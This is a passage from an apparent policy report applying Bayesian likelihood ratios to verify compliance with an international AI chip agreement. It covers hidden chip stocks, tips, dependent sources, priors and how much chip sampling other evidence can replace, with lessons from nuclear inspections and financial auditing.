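β = 1 − (1 − β₁)(1 − β₂)(1 − β₃)(1 − β₄)(1 − β₅).

With a 10% failure rate at each of the five stages, the chance of missing a violation is 41% and the chance of detecting it is 59%, close to the illustrative 60%. The method helps show which stage needs work, but it requires estimates of five error rates. The failures may also not be independent, because an agency that is sure a state is honest will probably collect less information and dismiss more of what it collects. Listner and colleagues use the same formula for false alarms, which seems too pessimistic because a good analyst can reject a false report that a collector believed.

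### How secret nuclear programmes came to light

*Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023) reviews how well nuclear inspections have worked and finds that the strongest widely used systems had no known major failures and detected the few known attempts at serious violations. An earlier, weaker system concentrated on declared facilities and repeatedly failed to detect undeclared ones, although every programme it missed was discovered or abandoned before it produced a weapon. To find undeclared sites, international inspectors now rely partly on voluntary tips from national intelligence agencies.

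The National Academies concluded that in every known case the United States learned of a foreign nuclear weapons programme fairly early, well before that country had a weapon. American analysts were much less successful at estimating how large or advanced a programme was.

| Country | What the United States knew | What it got wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Soviet Union | Had identified the main facilities by 1948 | Most analysts expected the first test later than 1949 |
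| China | Found the main plants before they began operating | Expected the Lanzhou uranium plant to start too late |
| India | Had identified the facilities years before the first test | The 1974 test came as a surprise |
| Iraq | Had suspicions from the late 1970s | The programme was larger than analysts believed |

The sources varied. Satellites and aircraft photographed the Chinese plants. In 1977, a Soviet satellite found an apparent South African test site, and the Soviet Union told the United States about it. An Iranian opposition group revealed the secret facility at Natanz in 2002.

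The National Academies list ten countries individually and name six more that abandoned their nuclear programmes. Sixteen detections in sixteen cases would imply a detection rate of at least 83%, at the 95% confidence level, if the cases were a random sample, but the list cannot include programmes that nobody has discovered. Most of these programmes also had to build reactors or enrichment plants, whereas a state with a hidden stock of chips may already have everything it needs.

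The National Academies were much less confident about finding existing weapons and material. They judged that if inspectors checked only the accounts, Russia and the United States could each probably hide enough material for several hundred nuclear weapons, and Britain, France and China could each hide enough for one or two dozen. Someone comparing the accounts would miss a hidden stock one fifth the size of the margin of error about 94% of the time. In the example, someone doing the same kind of check on the chip balance would miss 10,000 hidden chips about 93% of the time. The National Academies stressed that the true chance of detection was higher because people might talk, and called human intelligence the "surest way" to locate a hidden store.

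Before the 1991 Gulf War, international inspectors visited Iraq's declared sites but failed to detect its secret nuclear weapons programme. Baker writes that Iraq nearly developed nuclear weapons despite the inspections, yet the National Academies count its programme among those the United States detected early. Both accounts can be true because American agencies had long suspected that Iraq wanted a weapon but did not know how much it had built. General suspicion would also be inadequate for a chip agreement if nobody knew which buildings to inspect.

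In 2003 the American and British governments made the opposite error, asserting that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons and was reviving its nuclear programme. After the invasion, search teams found neither weapons stockpiles nor an active nuclear programme. Much of the evidence for mobile biological weapons laboratories came from a single Iraqi defector in Germany, code-named Curveball, who later admitted that he had made it up. American analysts worked mainly from German accounts of his interviews, which reached them as almost a hundred separate reports. If a hundred reports were treated as independent and each given a likelihood ratio of only 1.1, the combined ratio would be nearly 14,000, even though they all came from the same man.

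Before the 2003 invasion of Iraq, the IAEA told the UN Security Council that documents about a supposed Iraqi purchase of uranium from Niger were forgeries. Its inspectors had also returned to Iraq in late 2002 and found no evidence of a revived nuclear programme. An analyst who believes that a guilty state would hide everything perfectly will assign a likelihood ratio of 1 to an inspection that finds nothing, so no inspection can ever clear the state.

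### How much China could hide before a deal

Secret AI projects may be harder to find than secret nuclear ones. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* points out that chips and data centres are the only physically conspicuous inputs to AI research, and that the research needs relatively few chips. Koopmanschap and Barten think a facility with 100,000 H100-equivalents would be difficult to hide. They add that the largest facility a state could hide depends on what intelligence agencies can do by combining their methods, which is hard to judge from public information.

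In July 2026, the AI Futures Project, a group of forecasters, published an estimate as part of a scenario in which the United States and China agree to regulate AI together. The forecasters assume that the United States carries out their proposed policies competently and that China begins a competent effort to hide chips one year before the deal. They estimate with 80% confidence that China could then acquire between 0.1% and 1.4% of the world's AI computing power without giving the United States unambiguous evidence of a violation. A reader quotes this estimate in the comments on *Plan A*, the group's post about further research. The forecasters call the effort "diversion", but in this report, chips that disappear before a state declares its stock are a "hidden stock".

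If the same shares applied to the 20.2 million frontier AI chips that Epoch AI estimates exist worldwide, they would amount to roughly 20,000 to 280,000 chips. The example's hidden stock of 10,000 chips would be 0.05% of the worldwide total, which is below that range. The scenario itself involves many more chips, with a median estimate of 1.5 million H100-equivalents, according to the same reader. A reply adds that this number does not yet take detection into account.

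The estimate covers how much China could hide if it tried, but not how likely it is to try, so it cannot serve as a prior. "Unambiguous" is also a demanding standard. A tip that raised the probability of a hidden stock from 5.3% to 25% would not meet it, but would probably be enough for another government to ask for an inspection.

The forecasters write that many team members had different intuitions, that they still have "substantial uncertainty", and that further work could significantly improve the analysis. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026) gives similar figures, with 98.5% of existing chips traceable and 1.5% hidden. This is not independent support, because the article's author contributed some writing to the project and was describing its estimate.

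### Fabricated tips

People could invent tips for money, out of a grudge or on behalf of a government that wants to embarrass a rival. A state with hidden chips might also send false tips about itself to make inspectors waste their visits and stop trusting the channel. The table shows how false tips would change the ratios in the example.

| People who know of the hidden stock | Compliant years with a false tip | Ratio for a tip | Ratio for a silent year |
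|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 2% | 28 | 0.44 |
| 300 | 10% | 6 | 0.44 |
| 300 | 50% | 1.6 | 0.44 |
| 30 | 10% | 1.7 | 0.92 |
| 30 | 50% | 1.1 | 0.92 |

As false tips become more common, each tip becomes weaker evidence of a violation. A year without tips remains equally strong evidence of compliance, but such years become rarer. If false tips appeared in half of all compliant years, inspectors would usually have a tip that hardly changed their estimate.

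AI could make this problem worse. *Espionage in Our AI Future* (2026), an article in the CIA's journal, predicts that AI will flood the information environment with disinformation and noise, and that human sources will therefore matter more. One person could use AI to send a hundred messages to an anonymous reporting channel, each in a different style and with a convincing delivery note or photograph of a server room. Analysts would have to treat all hundred as possibly coming from one source, as the CIA did with multiple reports of one event. A whistleblower who meets an investigator in person is harder to fake, but AI could also make such meetings more dangerous. The article suggests that counterintelligence services could use crime-prediction tools to work out where foreign officers will meet their agents. Investigators might then receive fewer real tips and more false ones.

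The best defence against false tips is to ask for details that someone can check. The National Academies say the main difficulty in finding a hidden store is knowing where to look, and a tip that names a building solves it. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* proposes inspecting suspect sites identified from satellite images and public sources, although these sources might miss underwater or other well-hidden data centres. Suppose a tip has raised the probability of a hidden stock to 25%, and an inspection of the named building would find the chips 80% of the time if the stock exists. If inspectors find nothing, the likelihood ratio is 0.2 and the probability falls to about 6%, close to where it was before the tip.

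### Sources that a government cannot reveal

A government may be unable to show others a tip because the details could identify the person who sent it. The National Academies considered whether the United States would ask for an inspection in such a case. They thought the United States could usually present other evidence, such as commercial satellite photographs, and could share some secret information privately with other governments.

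A photograph can support a tip, but how much it adds depends on how the government found it. If a tip names one warehouse and an image shows unusually large cooling units on its roof, the image adds real evidence. If the tip mentions only "a warehouse in the north" and analysts search a thousand buildings until one looks suspicious, the image adds very little, because they would probably have found such a building even if the tip were false. Other governments that see only the final image cannot tell how it was found.

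Other governments may also have to judge the accusation itself. Suppose a government accuses the state whenever it receives a tip and also, for political reasons, in 20% of the years when it receives none. It would then make an accusation in 68% of years if there were a hidden stock and in 28% if there were not, so the accusation has a likelihood ratio of about 2.4. The accuser, who has seen the tip, puts the probability of a hidden stock at 25%. The other governments, starting from the same 5.3% and reasoning just as carefully but seeing only the accusation, should put it at about 12%.

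## Joining the evidence in one estimate

Governments that have seen different evidence will reach different probabilities, but even one that has seen everything has to combine chip checks, power readings, trade records, satellite images and tips into one estimate. If the pieces of evidence are conditionally independent, the analyst multiplies their likelihood ratios together, separately for diversion and for a hidden stock, and then multiplies the prior odds of each by the result.

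### The first year of the example

The table gives illustrative ratios for the state with a million declared chips, after a year in which all the evidence favoured compliance.

| Evidence | Ratio for diversion | Ratio for a hidden stock |
|---|---|---|
| 299 clean checks | 0.05 | 1 |
| Matching power readings at ten sites | 0.98 | 1 |
| Closed chip balance | 1 | 0.88 |
| Satellite search that finds nothing | 0.5 | 0.5 |
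| Year without a tip | 0.44 | 0.44 |
| Product (before rounding) | 0.011 | 0.196 |

The satellite ratio assumes that a search would find half of all secret sites with 10,000 chips. The ratio counts against diversion too, because diverted chips need a building and cooling if the state wants to use them. They also need people to move and run them, so a year without a tip is evidence against both violations.

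| Possibility | Prior | Product of ratios | Prior × product | Posterior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compliance | 0.90 | 1 | 0.9000 | 98.86% |
| Diversion | 0.05 | 0.011 | 0.0005 | 0.06% |
| Hidden stock | 0.05 | 0.196 | 0.0098 | 1.08% |

Each posterior probability is its entry in the fourth column divided by the column's sum. The hidden stock alone has a probability of 1.1%, so the estimate misses the 1% target even before the analyst adds the probability of diversion.

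The total is only slightly above the 1% target. It would fall below 1% if the search would find 57% of secret sites instead of 50%, and would be 1.4% if the search would find only 40%. Nobody can measure a search's success rate that precisely, so we can't tell from this estimate whether the state has met the target. Better evidence about secret sites would help more than further chip checks, which would hardly change the total because diversion now contributes so little to it.

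Listner and colleagues similarly estimate the chance that a secret nuclear weapons programme escapes notice by multiplying the chances that each inspection measure misses each step. This is valid only if a state that evades one measure is no more likely than other states to evade the next.

### When sources fail together

That assumption is doubtful for a hidden stock. A careful state might defeat the satellite search by spreading its chips over many small sites, and also prevent whistleblowing by telling very few people. A careless state might do neither. The table shows how often each source would find nothing if half of all hidden stocks belonged to careful states.

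| Result if there is a hidden stock | Careless state | Careful state | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search finds nothing | 10% | 90% | 50% |
| No tip in a year | 10% | 70% | 40% |
| Neither finds anything | 1% | 63% | 32% |

On average, each source performs as it did in the first-year calculation. If the two sources were independent, both would fail 20% of the time, but they fail together 32% of the time. This raises the combined ratio, including the chip balance, from 0.20 to 0.31 and the probability of a hidden stock from 1.1% to 1.7%.

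Sources can also be dependent because one copies the other. Suppose two informants each send a tip 50% of the time if there is a hidden stock and 10% of the time if there is none. One tip has a likelihood ratio of 5. Two independent tips have a ratio of 25, which would raise the probability of a hidden stock from 5.3% to 58%.

Now suppose that 80% of the time the second informant simply repeats what the first one does, and otherwise acts independently. The probability of two tips is then

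0.5 × (0.8 + 0.2 × 0.5) = 0.45 if there is a hidden stock, and

0.1 × (0.8 + 0.2 × 0.1) = 0.082 if there is none.

The joint ratio is 0.45 / 0.082, or about 5.5, which raises the probability to only 23%, compared with 22% from the first tip alone. Even if the second informant copied the first only 20% of the time, the joint ratio would be about 11, less than half of what multiplication gives. The ratio falls mostly because copying makes it much more common for both informants to raise a false alarm. Two independent informants would both be wrong only once in a hundred cases.

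When the informants disagree, the second cannot have copied the first, so the analyst can count both in full. A tip from one and silence from the other have a joint ratio of 2.8, whatever the rate of copying.

### Six layers of verification

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* proposes six "largely independent" layers of verification for rules on large-scale AI. Three are technical: security features inside the chips, devices that intercept data passing between chips, and sensors such as power meters. The others are whistleblower programmes, interviews with staff, and national intelligence. According to the paper, a full version of any one layer could verify compliance on its own.

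The paper uses "independent" more loosely than probability theorists do. The researchers sorted verification methods into groups that overlap as little as possible, so that each group could cover every part of the problem. This makes the layers different in kind, but it does not show that they would fail independently.

Whistleblower programmes, interviews and foreign spies are the three layers that rely on people, and they are the most likely to fail together. According to the paper, whistleblower programmes depend on the number and loyalty of accomplices, while interviews depend on how well those accomplices can lie. A small, vetted and closely watched group could defeat both, and would also be hard for foreign spies to recruit from.

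For example, suppose each of these three layers would expose 60% of hidden stocks and never raise a false alarm. If the layers were independent, 6% of hidden stocks would escape all three. But a third of hidden stocks might be held by groups so loyal that no layer can expose them, while each layer exposes 90% of the rest. Each layer would still expose 60% overall, but 33% would escape all three. Intelligence agencies can reduce this dependence by intercepting communications or breaking into computers, neither of which requires anyone to talk.

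The technical layers also share weaknesses, since all of them need hardware that both sides can trust. They offer less protection against a hidden stock of chips than their number suggests, because monitoring devices at declared sites cannot observe chips kept elsewhere. One proposed solution is to make chips that run only if they comply with the rules. According to the paper, this would be only a partly independent backup to other methods, because governments would first have to find chip factories and perhaps older data centres. They would probably use satellite images and human sources, which the analyst has already counted. A state that hid old chips with incomplete records would therefore mainly have to worry about the three layers that rely on people.

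Dependence can also help the inspectors. The paper argues that defeating technical checks takes people, any of whom might reveal the violation. One specialist told the researchers that many people at the manufacturer would normally learn of a change to an existing chip design. A state that put a data centre underwater to hide it from satellites might have to hire one of the few companies that know how to build one. If evading the search raised the number of people who knew from 30 to 300, the ratio for a year in which no one came forward would fall from 0.92 to 0.44. Multiplying average ratios would then understate the evidence for compliance.

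### Drawing the connections as a network

Analysts can keep track of these connections with a Bayesian network, a diagram in which each uncertain fact is a point and arrows run from causes to effects without forming loops. Each point has a table of the fact's probabilities for each combination of its direct causes. Software can update the probabilities throughout the network when new evidence arrives.

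*Constrained Bayesian Networks* (Beaumont and Huth, 2017) illustrates this with a textbook example about two neighbours, Holmes and Watson. Rain can wet both lawns, while Holmes's sprinkler wets only his own. If Watson's lawn is wet, Holmes's is more likely to be wet, because rain may have caused both. Once we know whether it rained, learning whether Watson's lawn is wet doesn't change how likely Holmes's is to be wet.

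In the chip example, the state's carefulness corresponds to the rain. One arrow runs from it to the search result and another to the tips. The calculation for careful and careless states is this small network worked out by hand. To represent the copied tip, the analyst would draw an arrow from the first informant to the second.

A network forces analysts to state which sources depend on each other, but it also requires them to estimate how many states would be careful and how often each source would fail for each kind of state. There are no records of hidden AI chips to base these estimates on.

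Beaumont and Huth designed constrained Bayesian networks for subjects with little or no data. The analyst can enter a variable with a limited range in place of an exact probability, and can also link variables. For example, the analyst can set the chance that the sprinkler is on to half the chance of rain. If the chance of rain is then anywhere from 10% to 30%, the probability that Holmes's lawn is wet, given that Watson's is, ranges from 47% to 66%.

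To find such bounds, a program checks whether any permitted combination of values puts the result above a chosen level. If so, it tries a higher level, and if not, a lower one. It repeats this until it has found the maximum to the desired accuracy, and it finds the minimum in the same way.

For the hidden stock, an analyst might accept a ratio of 0.80 to 0.95 for the chip balance, 0.4 to 0.8 for the search and 0.3 to 0.7 for a silent year. With the 5% prior, and leaving diversion aside, the probability of a hidden stock then lies between 0.5% and 2.9%. The analyst might also assume that a state needs more helpers to hide its sites well enough to push the search ratio above 0.6, so the silent-year ratio can then be no more than 0.5. This lowers the upper bound to 2.2%. These ranges are illustrative, as the exact numbers were, but they show that the evidence cannot establish whether the probability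 is above or below 1%.

### Bounds for a nuclear inspection

Beaumont and Huth tested their method on a fictional inspection similar to one that Britain and Norway explored in 2007. A host country presents a closed box and declares that it contains a nuclear weapon. Inspectors may not look inside, because they could learn the weapon's design. Instead, they use a detector that shows a green light if it finds plutonium with the agreed composition and a red light otherwise.

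The host supplies a pool of these detectors. Inspectors choose one or two to use on the box and take away some of the unused ones to check for tampering. They are not allowed to examine a detector after using it, because it might retain secret information. The host could cheat by tampering with detectors, putting a substitute source of plutonium in the box, or both. The network uses the hypergeometric formula, which also gives the chance of a clean sample of chips, to calculate how likely inspectors are to pick an altered detector.

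Some probabilities came from tests of a real detector, but others were guesses, so Beaumont and Huth replaced several of them with variables.

| Question | Bounds |
|---|---|
| How likely are inspectors to find tampering if the method of cheating is unknown? | 0% to 19.7% |
| How does examining five detectors instead of one change the chance of finding tampering by a cheating host? | From 7 percentage points lower to 31 points higher |
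| What if inspectors are known to be skilled in both cases? | 3 to 14 points higher |
| How sensitive is the result to the estimate of inspectors' skill? | 1.17 to 3.58, where below 1 counts as robust |

If the host only substitutes the plutonium, inspectors have no chance of finding tampering because no detector has been altered. Beaumont and Huth therefore recommend a monitor at the entrance to detect radioactive material going in or out. Chip sampling similarly cannot detect a hidden stock of chips.

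Examining five detectors is better than examining one, except in extreme cases where inspectors would be highly skilled at examining one but very poor at examining five. Pool size matters less for some decisions. If inspectors act only when the probability of finding tampering exceeds about 26%, pools of 10 and 20 detectors always lead to the same decision, so a treaty could require the cheaper pool.

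These bounds account only for the uncertainties that Beaumont and Huth represented as variables. They kept other numbers in the network fixed, including some they had chosen somewhat arbitrarily. The method also becomes hard to compute as networks grow. Some formulas took up about 25 megabytes, which was too much for the solver, so Beaumont and Huth had to use simpler approximations.

### Choosing the prior

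The prior for a hidden stock affects the first-year result more than most of the evidence does. The table keeps the 5% prior for diversion and the same first-year evidence. Its last column shows how low the combined ratio for a hidden stock would have to be to reduce the total probability of a violation to 1%.

| Prior for a hidden stock | Posterior | Combined ratio needed |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.2% | 0.90 |
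| 5% | 1.1% | 0.17 |
| 20% | 5.0% | 0.035 |

A government with a prior of 1% would be satisfied, but one with a prior of 20% would need evidence more than five times as strong as the first year's. Rival governments could easily differ this much, and the inspected state would presumably argue for a prior close to zero.

An international inspectorate need not give every state the same prior. Listner and colleagues call for "differentiation without discrimination", in which inspectors may treat states differently if they apply the same transparent and reproducible procedure to all. Experts grade each step towards a nuclear weapon from 0 (very attractive) to 3 (very unattractive) for its difficulty, duration and cost. They leave out steps a state cannot take, such as misusing an enrichment plant it does not have.

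Listner and colleagues use these grades to predict a state's choices, but a chip agreement could use similar grades to set priors. Inspectors could ask the same published questions about each state, such as whether it makes its own AI chips and how many of its chips predate reliable records. The same rule would then give a state with a chip factory a higher prior than one without. However, these questions would measure opportunity better than intention, and states would argue over how much each answer should count.

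The parties would not have to agree on a prior if inspectors published the likelihood ratios and the highest prior at which the evidence still meets the target. In the example, with the prior for diversion held at 5%, the highest prior for a hidden stock is about 4.4%. Governments with a lower prior could accept the result, and those with a higher one would know how much more evidence they need.

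Whoever sets the prior must leave out evidence that will enter the calculation later. If a government raised its prior to 20% because of a tip and then multiplied by the tip's likelihood ratio, it would count the tip twice.

### Reports from sources that are only partly trusted

Much of the evidence will come from governments and informants with interests of their own. *Learning with Confidence* (Richardson, 2025) distinguishes trust in a report from the probability that its claim is true. We can distrust a source and still think its claim is probable because we already believed the claim.

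In one simple version, trust is a number between 0 and 1, the fraction of the way a report moves us from our current belief to the one we would hold if we accepted the report completely. Two independent reports with trust *s* and *t* have a combined trust of *s* + *t* − *st*, so two reports with trust 0.5 together move us 75% of the way.

Repeating a fully trusted report changes nothing, because we have already accepted it. But an analyst who unknowingly receives the same half-trusted report three times will move half the remaining distance towards its conclusion each time, and end up 87.5% of the way there. Richardson points out a similar effect in machine learning, where repeating an example in the training data increases the model's confidence in it, often unintentionally. Removing duplicates from the data can help, and intelligence analysts could do the same with reports if each one carried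 a record of its original source.

Economists have studied how to update on a report when its source may have misdescribed how it produces reports. Noor and Yang (2026), in *Belief Updating without Complete Trust*, start from ordinary Bayesian updating and drop one assumption, that only the ratio of the stated probabilities matters. They show that the likelihood ratio then becomes

(τσ₁ + (1 − τ)ρ₁) / (τσ₀ + (1 − τ)ρ₀).

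Here σ₁ and σ₀ are the stated probabilities of the report with and without a violation. ρ₁ and ρ₀ are the probabilities that apply if the stated ones are wrong, and τ is the degree of trust.

Suppose an ally warns of a hidden stock. The ally says its method gives such a warning 60% of the time if there is a hidden stock and 10% of the time if there is none, which would make the likelihood ratio 6. The government receiving the warning thinks there is a 70% chance that this description is accurate. If it is not, the government thinks the ally would issue the warning half the time whether or not there is a stock. Accounting for both possibilities, the likelihood ratio is (0.42 + 0.15) / (0.07 + 0.15), or about 2.6.

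If the warning were of a much rarer kind, with stated probabilities of 6% and 1%, the stated ratio would still be 6. But the ratio after allowing for distrust would drop to 1.2, assuming that a dishonest ally would send this kind of warning as readily as the more common kind. Noor and Yang compare this to an email in which a colleague asks for money, a request so unusual that the recipient suspects a scam.

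The CIA's method of raising a ratio to the power of a report's reliability does not account for this effect. With a reliability of 0.7, it reduces a ratio of 6 to 3.5 for both the common warning and the rare one. Noor and Yang also find that power rules like this one can be inconsistent. An analyst using such a rule might make the same choice whichever of two processes they knew had produced a report, but a different choice if they didn't know which one had.

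Incomplete trust seems to be common. Noor and Yang cite an experiment by Hu (2026) in which 95% of participants behaved as if they did not fully trust the experimenters' description of the source of their information.

It can also produce a form of confirmation bias in people who reason correctly. A government that puts the probability of a hidden stock at 5% finds the ally's common warning surprising, and its trust in the ally falls from 70% to 37%. A government that starts at 50% is less surprised, and its trust falls only to 62%. If the ally later issues the same kind of warning about a different state, the first government will assign it a likelihood ratio of about 1.5 and the second a ratio of about 2.2.

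## How much sampling other evidence can replace

A power reading that matches the declared use, a year without signs of a violation and a clean sample of chips all enter the estimate as likelihood ratios, so analysts can calculate how much of one kind of evidence can replace another. If other evidence already favours compliance, inspectors can check fewer chips and still reach the same probability of compliance.

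### The exchange rate

Suppose a piece of evidence is L times as probable if the state is complying as it is if the state has diverted chips. Its likelihood ratio is then 1/L. A sample of n clean checks has a ratio of (1 − f)ⁿ, where f is the fraction of chips missing, so the evidence is worth as much as the sample when

(1 − f)ⁿ = 1/L.

Taking logarithms and solving for n gives the number of checks the evidence replaces:

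n = ln(L) / −ln(1 − f).

| Evidence favours compliance by | Checks saved if 1% of chips are missing | Checks saved if 0.1% are missing |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 1 | 69 | 693 |
| 5 to 1 | 160 | 1,609 |
| 10 to 1 | 229 | 2,301 |
| 20 to 1 | 298 | 2,994 |

Each doubling of L saves the same number of checks, about 69 in the first column and 693 in the second.

Other evidence usually gets weaker as the diversion shrinks, so it may save fewer checks against small diversions than the second column suggests. Power readings save the most checks when the diversion is large, which is also when inspectors need fewer checks. In the illustrative example, a matching power reading with an error of 5 MW favours compliance by 7.4 to 1 over a diversion of 10,000 chips from one site. It replaces 199 of the 299 checks that inspectors would otherwise need for 95% detection. Against a diversion of 1,000 chips, the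 same reading favours compliance by only 1.02 to 1 and replaces 20 of about 3,000 checks.

Financial auditors make the same trade. The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) oversees the auditors of companies listed in the United States, and its standard on sampling, PCAOB's *AS 2315*, gives the formula

TD = AR / (IR × CR × AP).

AR is the risk the auditor will accept of missing a serious error in the accounts. IR is the risk that such an error arises, CR the risk that the company's own controls miss it, and AP the risk that the auditor's other tests miss it. TD is the risk the auditor can then accept that the sample misses it. If AR is 5% and the auditor has no other reassurance, TD is also 5%. If the company's controls would miss half of all serious errors and the auditor's other tests would miss 30% of those, TD rises to 33%. For errors that affect 1% of items, this would cut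 the sample from 299 items to 110. If the controls would miss only 10%, the auditor may not need a sample.

The PCAOB cautions that the model leaves out some factors and depends on the auditor's judgement. The model also treats the risks as independent, which is as doubtful when a company's managers are committing fraud as when a state is hiding chips.

### The limit set by hidden stocks

No number of clean samples from the declared stock can replace other evidence about a hidden stock, because those samples cannot reveal one. In the example, clean samples alone can never bring the total probability of a violation below 5.3%. To reach 1%, the ratios for the two violations must total no more than about 0.18, so other evidence must favour compliance over a hidden stock by at least 5.5 to 1, however large the sample.

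Above that limit, better evidence about hidden stocks reduces the number of chips to check, because both violations have to fit within the same 1%. The table assumes that sampling is the only evidence about diversion.

| Evidence against a hidden stock | Clean checks needed to reach 1% |
|---|---|
| 5 to 1 | No number is enough |
| 6 to 1 | 417 |
| 8 to 1 | 286 |
| 10 to 1 | 250 |
| 20 to 1 | 202 |
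| Certainty that there is none | 170 |

In the first year of the example, the evidence against a hidden stock came to 5.1 to 1, so no sample could have met the target. Strengthening the evidence to 6 to 1 would have made the target reachable, and strengthening it to 8 to 1 would have reduced the sample by 131 checks. Improvements beyond 20 to 1 save very few checks.

Inspectors could avoid the limit by sampling from a different list. The PCAOB notes that auditors cannot find sales missing from a company's books by sampling the books, and suggests sampling shipping documents instead. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* proposes a similar approach for chips, called whole-life sampling, in which inspectors pick from all the chips manufactured.

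In the example, the state made or imported 1.1 million chips, so a hidden stock of 10,000 would be 0.9% of them. Suppose inspectors picked 187 serial numbers from the makers' lists and traced every one to a declared rack, a foreign buyer or a scrapyard. That result would be 5.5 times as likely if the state were complying as if it had the hidden stock. About seven of the 187 would be scrapped chips, and a certificate might be the only evidence that they were scrapped. The method also fails if the hidden chips are not on the lists, either because the state bought them before the lists began or because it made them in secret.

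### The example after two years

Suppose the illustrative state goes a second year without a tip, and that this year is independent of the first. With the closed chip balance and the satellite search that found nothing, the combined ratio for a hidden stock is

0.88 × 0.5 × 0.44 × 0.44 = 0.087,

or about 11.5 to 1 in favour of compliance. The ratio for diversion can then be at most 0.095. Inspectors draw their only sample at the end of the second year. The 5% prior for diversion covers anything the state has done by then, so the calculation adds nothing for diversion that begins during the second year.

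| Evidence about diversion | Ratio before sampling | Clean checks needed |
|---|---|---|
| Sample only | 1 | 235 |
| Matching power readings, all missing chips from one site | 0.14 | 36 |
| Matching power readings, missing chips taken equally from ten sites | 0.82 | 215 |

When a state has taken 10,000 chips, power readings save inspectors 199 checks if this creates one 10 MW gap, but only 20 if it creates ten 1 MW gaps at different sites. A meter registers the single large gap far more easily, while a random sample works equally well either way. If the two patterns were equally likely, inspectors would need 161 checks. If the ten readings shared all their error, the saving in the ten-site case would fall from 20 checks to two.

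Replicas can make other evidence necessary. If non-working replicas have an even chance of fooling the inspectors' method completely, as in the earlier example, the sampling ratio never falls below 0.5 and no number of checks would reach the target. If all the chips came from one site, matching power readings would make 92 checks enough.

This calculation is more cautious than the first-year estimate, which also counted the satellite search and the lack of tips as evidence against diversion. A state could remove chips a week before the inspection, after the search had ended and before anyone had had time to talk. If any diverted chips had been missing for the whole two years, the search and the lack of tips would count in full, and inspectors would need only five clean checks, or none if they also had matching power readings. Analysts therefore have to decide how recent a diversion they want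 to rule out before they can say how many checks other evidence replaces.

### If the second quiet year adds little

If a third of hidden stocks never produce a genuine tip, as in the earlier example, two silent years have a combined ratio of 0.35 instead of 0.20. The evidence against a hidden stock then falls from 11.5:1 to about 6.4:1, which is close to the limit. The ratio for diversion can then be no more than 0.027.

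| Evidence about diversion | Checks if the years are independent | Checks if a third of hidden stocks never leak |
|---|---|---|
| Sample only | 235 | About 360 |
| Power readings, one site | 36 | About 160 |
| Power readings, ten sites | 215 | About 340 |

Changing an assumption about whistleblowers adds about 125 chip checks in every row, even though this calculation doesn't use whistleblowers as evidence about diversion. The change weakens the evidence about a hidden stock, which leaves less of the 1% for diversion, so inspectors have to be surer that no diversion has occurred.

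Auditors face a similar question when they reuse last year's results. *Priors in a Bayesian audit* (Wetzels, 2021) shows how they can put existing information, such as an earlier audit, into a prior. *Practical Benefits of Discounting Historical Audit Samples using Normalized Power Priors* (Derks, Mensink and colleagues, 2025) also uses the current data to estimate how much to discount the old data. Methods of this kind raise the old evidence to a power between 0 and 1. The weaker assumption about tips amounts to giving the second silent year a power of about 0.29.

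However, the current data may be a poor guide to the right discount for tips. Two years without tips would look the same whether each year deserved full weight as evidence or the same loyal group had kept quiet in both. Analysts would have to learn from other cases how often people keep such secrets.

### Evidence that calls for more inspection

The same exchange rate applies to unfavourable evidence. If new evidence is five times as probable under diversion as under compliance, inspectors need about 160 more clean checks to offset it, which raises the 235 in the example to 395. For a diversion of 0.1% of the stock, they would need about 1,600 more. A government that wants to use favourable evidence to reduce inspections should also be ready to accept these increases.

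Evidence that points to a particular site can make inspection much more efficient. Suppose the meter at one of the ten sites reads 90 MW instead of 100 MW. If the meter's error is 5 MW, this reading raises the odds that 10,000 chips have left that site about sevenfold. Inspectors sampling from the whole list would need 199 clean checks to offset the reading. If they sampled only at that site, where 10% of the chips would be missing instead of 1%, 19 clean checks would be enough. But they would learn nothing about the other nine sites from these 19 checks, and they would still have to make some visits that weren't prompted by suspicion.

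Checking more of the declared chips does not help if the evidence points to a hidden stock. Inspectors have to go to the suspected building, so they need the right to visit places the state has not declared. Baker calls these visits "challenge inspections" and would use them to settle suspicions about secret data centres and chip factories. They depend heavily on outside information. Baker looks at four states where the IAEA investigated sites that turned out to be undeclared nuclear facilities, and finds that tips from intelligence agencies were the main or only reason for the investigation in three. The fourth was Iraq, where inspectors had exceptional powers after the Gulf War.

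### Fewer chips or fewer visits

Inspectors may check fewer chips and still have to visit almost every site. A random sample of 36 chips from the whole list would include chips from 9.8 of the ten sites on average. In the one-site case, the power readings would therefore save 199 checks but almost no travel.

To make fewer visits, inspectors would have to choose a few sites at random and check more chips at each. Since they would not know how the state had spread its removals, the plan would have to work whether the missing chips all came from one site or were split equally among several sites or all ten. The table gives the fewest visits that meet the target in the two-year example, assuming independent silent years and independent errors across meters.

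| Matching power readings | Sites visited | Checks at each site | Total checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | 24 | 240 |
| Error of 14 MW | 9 | 36 | 324 |
| Error of 5 MW | 5 | 55 | 275 |

Without power readings, even nine visits would leave a 10% chance of missing the one site with a gap, which is more than the 9.5% the target allows. With good readings, inspectors can skip half the sites, because the meters already make a large gap at any of them unlikely. Four visits would be enough if the state had taken all the chips from one site, but not if it had taken half the chips from each of two sites. Compared with no readings, the better meters save five visits but require 35 more chip checks.

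That is a good trade if checking one more chip adds little burden once inspectors are inside. In a rough estimate, Baker assumes that examining one chip puts 100 chips out of use for a day. At that rate, 275 checks would use up less than 0.01% of the illustrative state's yearly computing time. Nuclear inspections can be much more disruptive. Baker cites IAEA publications that describe up to ten inspectors spending one to two weeks on a full inventory of a large facility, and facilities usually shut down for inventories.

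### What a visit costs

Visits also cost little compared with the value of the chips. In *Export Auditors as Market-Powered Export Enforcement*, Grunewald proposes that accredited private firms inspect exported American chips. Auditors would make about 70 visits a month for every million chips, going more often to larger sites. This would give a 95% chance of detecting the diversion of a randomly chosen chip within six months. It would cost about $2.5 million a year, or roughly $3,000 a visit. Grunewald calls this an upper bound because auditors would have an incentive to find cheaper methods.

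Saving money is a poor reason to replace inspections with other evidence. At $3,000 per visit, making five fewer visits would save the parties $15,000. Grunewald puts the yearly cost of inspections at 0.005% of the chips' purchase price, which implies that a million chips cost about $50 billion. An international team inspecting a rival power's data centres would probably cost much more than a commercial auditor, but even at a hundred times the price, the five visits would cost $1.5 million.

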